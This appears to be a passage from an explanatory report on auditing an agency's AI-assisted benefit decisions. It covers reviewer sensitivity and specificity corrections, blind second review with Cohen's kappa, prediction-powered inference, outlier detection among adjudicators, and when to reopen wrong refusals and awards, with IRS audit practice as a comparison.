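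A larger problem is that the models need data from new audits. Tax Policy Center's *Better Service, Better Data, Smarter Audits* describes research by Brandon Anderson, another of Henderson's co-authors, on how often to retrain them as taxpayers change their behaviour. But CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the IRS had almost 10,000 fewer audit and collection staff in January 2026 than in the 2024 financial year, and that its audit revenue fell by 35 per cent in 2025. Officials quoted in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* expect that fewer audits will leave too little data to retrain the models reliably, for instance after a change in tax law.

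Random audits are tempting to cut because they bring in the least money, and the damage from cutting them takes years to appear. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* notes that the projection of underpaid tax for 2022 still drew on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and that an update due in autumn 2025 had not appeared. A benefits agency that stops random sampling could likewise end up judging its current drafting tool by errors that an older tool made.

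### Correcting for imperfect reviewers

Reviewers miss some bad decisions and object to some sound ones. Their sensitivity is the share of bad decisions they catch, and their specificity is the share of sound decisions they pass. If the agency knows both, it can correct the observed rate with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

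Suppose the reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The observed rate of 5 per cent then implies a true rate of 0.03/0.78, or about 3.8 per cent. Of the 50 decisions they called bad in the sample of 1,000, about 31 were bad and about 19 were sound. They also missed about eight bad decisions.

The correction widens the gap between the two groups of cases. The rate for long diaries rises from 23 to about 27 per cent because reviewers missed some errors there. The rate for the other decisions falls from 3 to about 1.3 per cent because most of the errors reviewers recorded there were false alarms.

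When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 0.99 instead of 0.98, the agency's true rate would be 5.1 per cent, and at 0.97 it would be 2.6 per cent. At 0.95, false alarms alone would account for everything the reviewers found. The correction also widens the margin of error from 1.4 to at least 1.7 points, before we allow for uncertainty about the reviewers.

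The agency can use seeded errors to measure the reviewers' sensitivity. To measure a specificity of 0.98 to within one percentage point, it would have to give them about 750 decisions that it already knows to be sound. Having a second person check each of the 50 recorded errors and dismiss the false alarms would take less work, but it would not recover the eight errors that the reviewers missed.

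The IRS adjusts its estimate of underreporting by individuals to account for errors its examiners miss. It compares examiners who audited similar returns, estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, and raises the total accordingly. GAO's *Tax Gap* reports that this raised the estimate from $145 billion to $278 billion. The adjustment leaves out evasion that no examiner can detect, and it can magnify the mistakes of examiners who wrongly allege evasion. IRS officials told GAO that they can't easily test the method because they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice, but a benefits agency can have two people review the same decision whenever it wants.

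### Blind second review

A second review is informative only if the second reviewer does not know what the first one concluded or whether software flagged the case. She should also receive a random sample of the decisions that the first reviewer passed, because if she saw only suspected errors, she would know what answer to expect.

Suppose two people independently review 400 decisions from the agency's random sample. Each calls 20 of them bad, but they agree on only 10 of those. They also agree on the 370 that neither objected to, so they agree in 95 per cent of cases. That sounds impressive, but two people who each picked 20 decisions blindly would agree about 90.5 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

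kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The statistic is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Here it is (0.95 − 0.905)/0.095, or 0.47, which is mediocre for a question as definite as whether a figure matches the file.

The 20 disputed decisions help show how accurate each reviewer is. Suppose a third reviewer, who doesn't know who objected to what, upholds the 10 shared objections and five of the disputed ones, making 15 known errors. If the first reviewer found 13 of these and the second found 12, their sensitivities were 0.87 and 0.80. They also raised seven and eight false alarms, respectively, among the 385 sound decisions, so each had a specificity of about 0.98.

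These sensitivities may be too high, because the 15 leave out anything that both reviewers missed. If the reviewers miss errors independently, they probably both missed one decision at most. But if neither looks for evidence the decisions omitted, they could agree perfectly and both miss every omission. In an IRS pilot that GAO describes, two teams of examiners independently looked at the same returns from very wealthy people and mostly identified different issues. An agency could likewise ask reviewers from another office, who may have different habits, to check the same decisions.

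### Combining machine checks with expert review

A program can compare all 100,000 decisions with their files, but it makes mistakes, while experts are more reliable but can read only a few. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. The program's verdicts on every case give a provisional rate, and the experts' random sample shows how far to adjust it:

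estimated rate = program's rate on all cases + (experts' rate − program's rate) in the sample

Suppose the program flags 5,000 of the 100,000 decisions, or 5 per cent. Experts review a random sample of 1,000 from the full 100,000 and find that 40 are bad. The program flagged 45 of the same 1,000, of which 34 were bad and 11 were not, and it missed six bad ones. Its rate in the sample was half a percentage point too high, so the estimate for the agency is 5.0 − 0.5, or 4.5 per cent.

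The experts alone would have estimated 4.0 per cent, with a margin of 1.2 points. The combined estimate is higher because the sample happened to contain a smaller share of flagged decisions than the agency as a whole, and its margin is 0.8 points. The experts would have had to read about 2,260 decisions instead of 1,000 to get that margin without the program, which would have taken another 630 hours.

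The program doesn't have to be accurate for the estimate to be sound, but other conditions must hold:

1. **The experts' cases are a random sample of the cases the program read.** If reviewers chose them by risk, the agency has to weight them by their chance of selection.
2. **The program stays the same.** The agency can't use a correction for one version with the flags from another, or adjust the program to fit the sample and then use that sample to correct it.
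3. **The experts are right.** The method corrects the program's mistakes but leaves theirs in, so the agency needs second reviews first.

A poor program can make the estimate less precise. When bad decisions are rare, even a program that is right 92 per cent of the time can be useless for the estimate. If it raised false alarms on 7 per cent of decisions and wrongly passed another 1 per cent, the margin of error would grow to about 1.7 points, and the agency would do better to ignore the program. Later versions of the method give a weak program less weight.

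The better program's flags are also worth following up individually, since about three in four were right. Reading all 5,000 flagged decisions would take 2,500 hours. The random sample and the second reviews add about 700 hours, so an agency with 200 adjudicators would need roughly two full-time reviewers. They would still miss around 600 bad decisions that the program never flagged.

### Looking for outliers

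The flags can also show where bad decisions cluster. The average adjudicator has 25 of the 5,000 flags, but chance alone would give most people between about 15 and 35. If the agency investigated everyone above 35, about four of them each year would just have been unlucky. With a limit of 40, it would investigate one such person every few years.

The comparison has to account for the kinds of cases each adjudicator handles. An adjudicator who decides mostly long-diary claims will easily exceed 40 flags, even if she is more careful than her colleagues. The agency should compare her flag count with the number she would have if each of her cases were flagged at the average rate for its type. If reviewers then check only whether the facts in her decisions match the files, they can do so without encroaching on her decisional independence.

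Grouping decisions by office, template or model version is often more useful, because one repair can correct thousands of letters. Clusters of successful appeals can also help, as they did at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. It takes time to tell whether a new version is worse. If the bad-decision rate is 4 per cent under version 4.1 of the drafting tool and 6 per cent under version 4.2, the difference probably won't be clear after the first 400 drafts but should be after 2,000.

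Outlier detection can't find a mistake that everybody makes. Robodebt averaged people's income the same way throughout Australia, so a comparison of offices would have found nothing unusual. To find such an error, an agency needs somebody to check a random sample of decisions against the law as well as the files.

### When to widen the review

The agency should decide in advance which results will lead it to investigate further, since a manager who sees the results first can easily find a reason to wait. The IRS plan for judging its new sampling method lists factors such as how many audits result in no change, but makes no single factor decisive. That flexibility is reasonable for choosing a sampling method, but it would make it too easy for an agency to do nothing about wrong refusals.

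A single bad decision is enough reason to re-examine others that the same fault could have affected. When a reviewer discovers that the tool dropped page 6 of Ms Lund's diary, the agency should stop using the tool for long diaries and search for every decision it drafted from one. The agency doesn't need to estimate an error rate first, because the fault will recur whenever the same conditions do. It should do the same kind of search when it finds a misquoted statute in a template or an invented judgment.

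If the cause is unknown, the agency can take a second sample. Suppose Mr Berg has more than 40 flags. Reviewers could read another 50 of his decisions, chosen at random, and widen the review if six or more are bad. If 20 per cent of his decisions are bad, they will find at least six about 95 per cent of the time. If the rate is an ordinary 4 per cent, they will do so only about once in 70 such samples. The threshold counts only confirmed errors, because false alarms could push a careful adjudicator over it.

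The agency also has to decide when to re-examine a whole group. Reading all 10,000 long-diary decisions would take 5,000 hours. At the corrected rate, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors would find about 2,150 bad decisions, or one every two hours and twenty minutes. In the other 90,000, they would need nearly 49 hours to find each bad decision. The agency should therefore read the first group in full and keep sampling the second.

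Reopening a decision goes further than re-examining it, because it can change what somebody receives. There is a strong case for reopening wrong refusals, even after the appeal deadline, because many of the people affected could not have known about the missing page. The agency could write to them, explain the fault and pay what it owes from the original date.

Wrong awards are harder to correct fairly than wrong refusals, because a carer who described her hours truthfully may have given up a job after the agency told her she qualified. Where the law allows, the agency could give her notice and a chance to reply, then correct future payments without reclaiming money it paid through its own mistake. It should still count these awards in its error rate, since reviewers who looked only at refusals would miss the cases where the drafting tool wrongly favoured the claimant.
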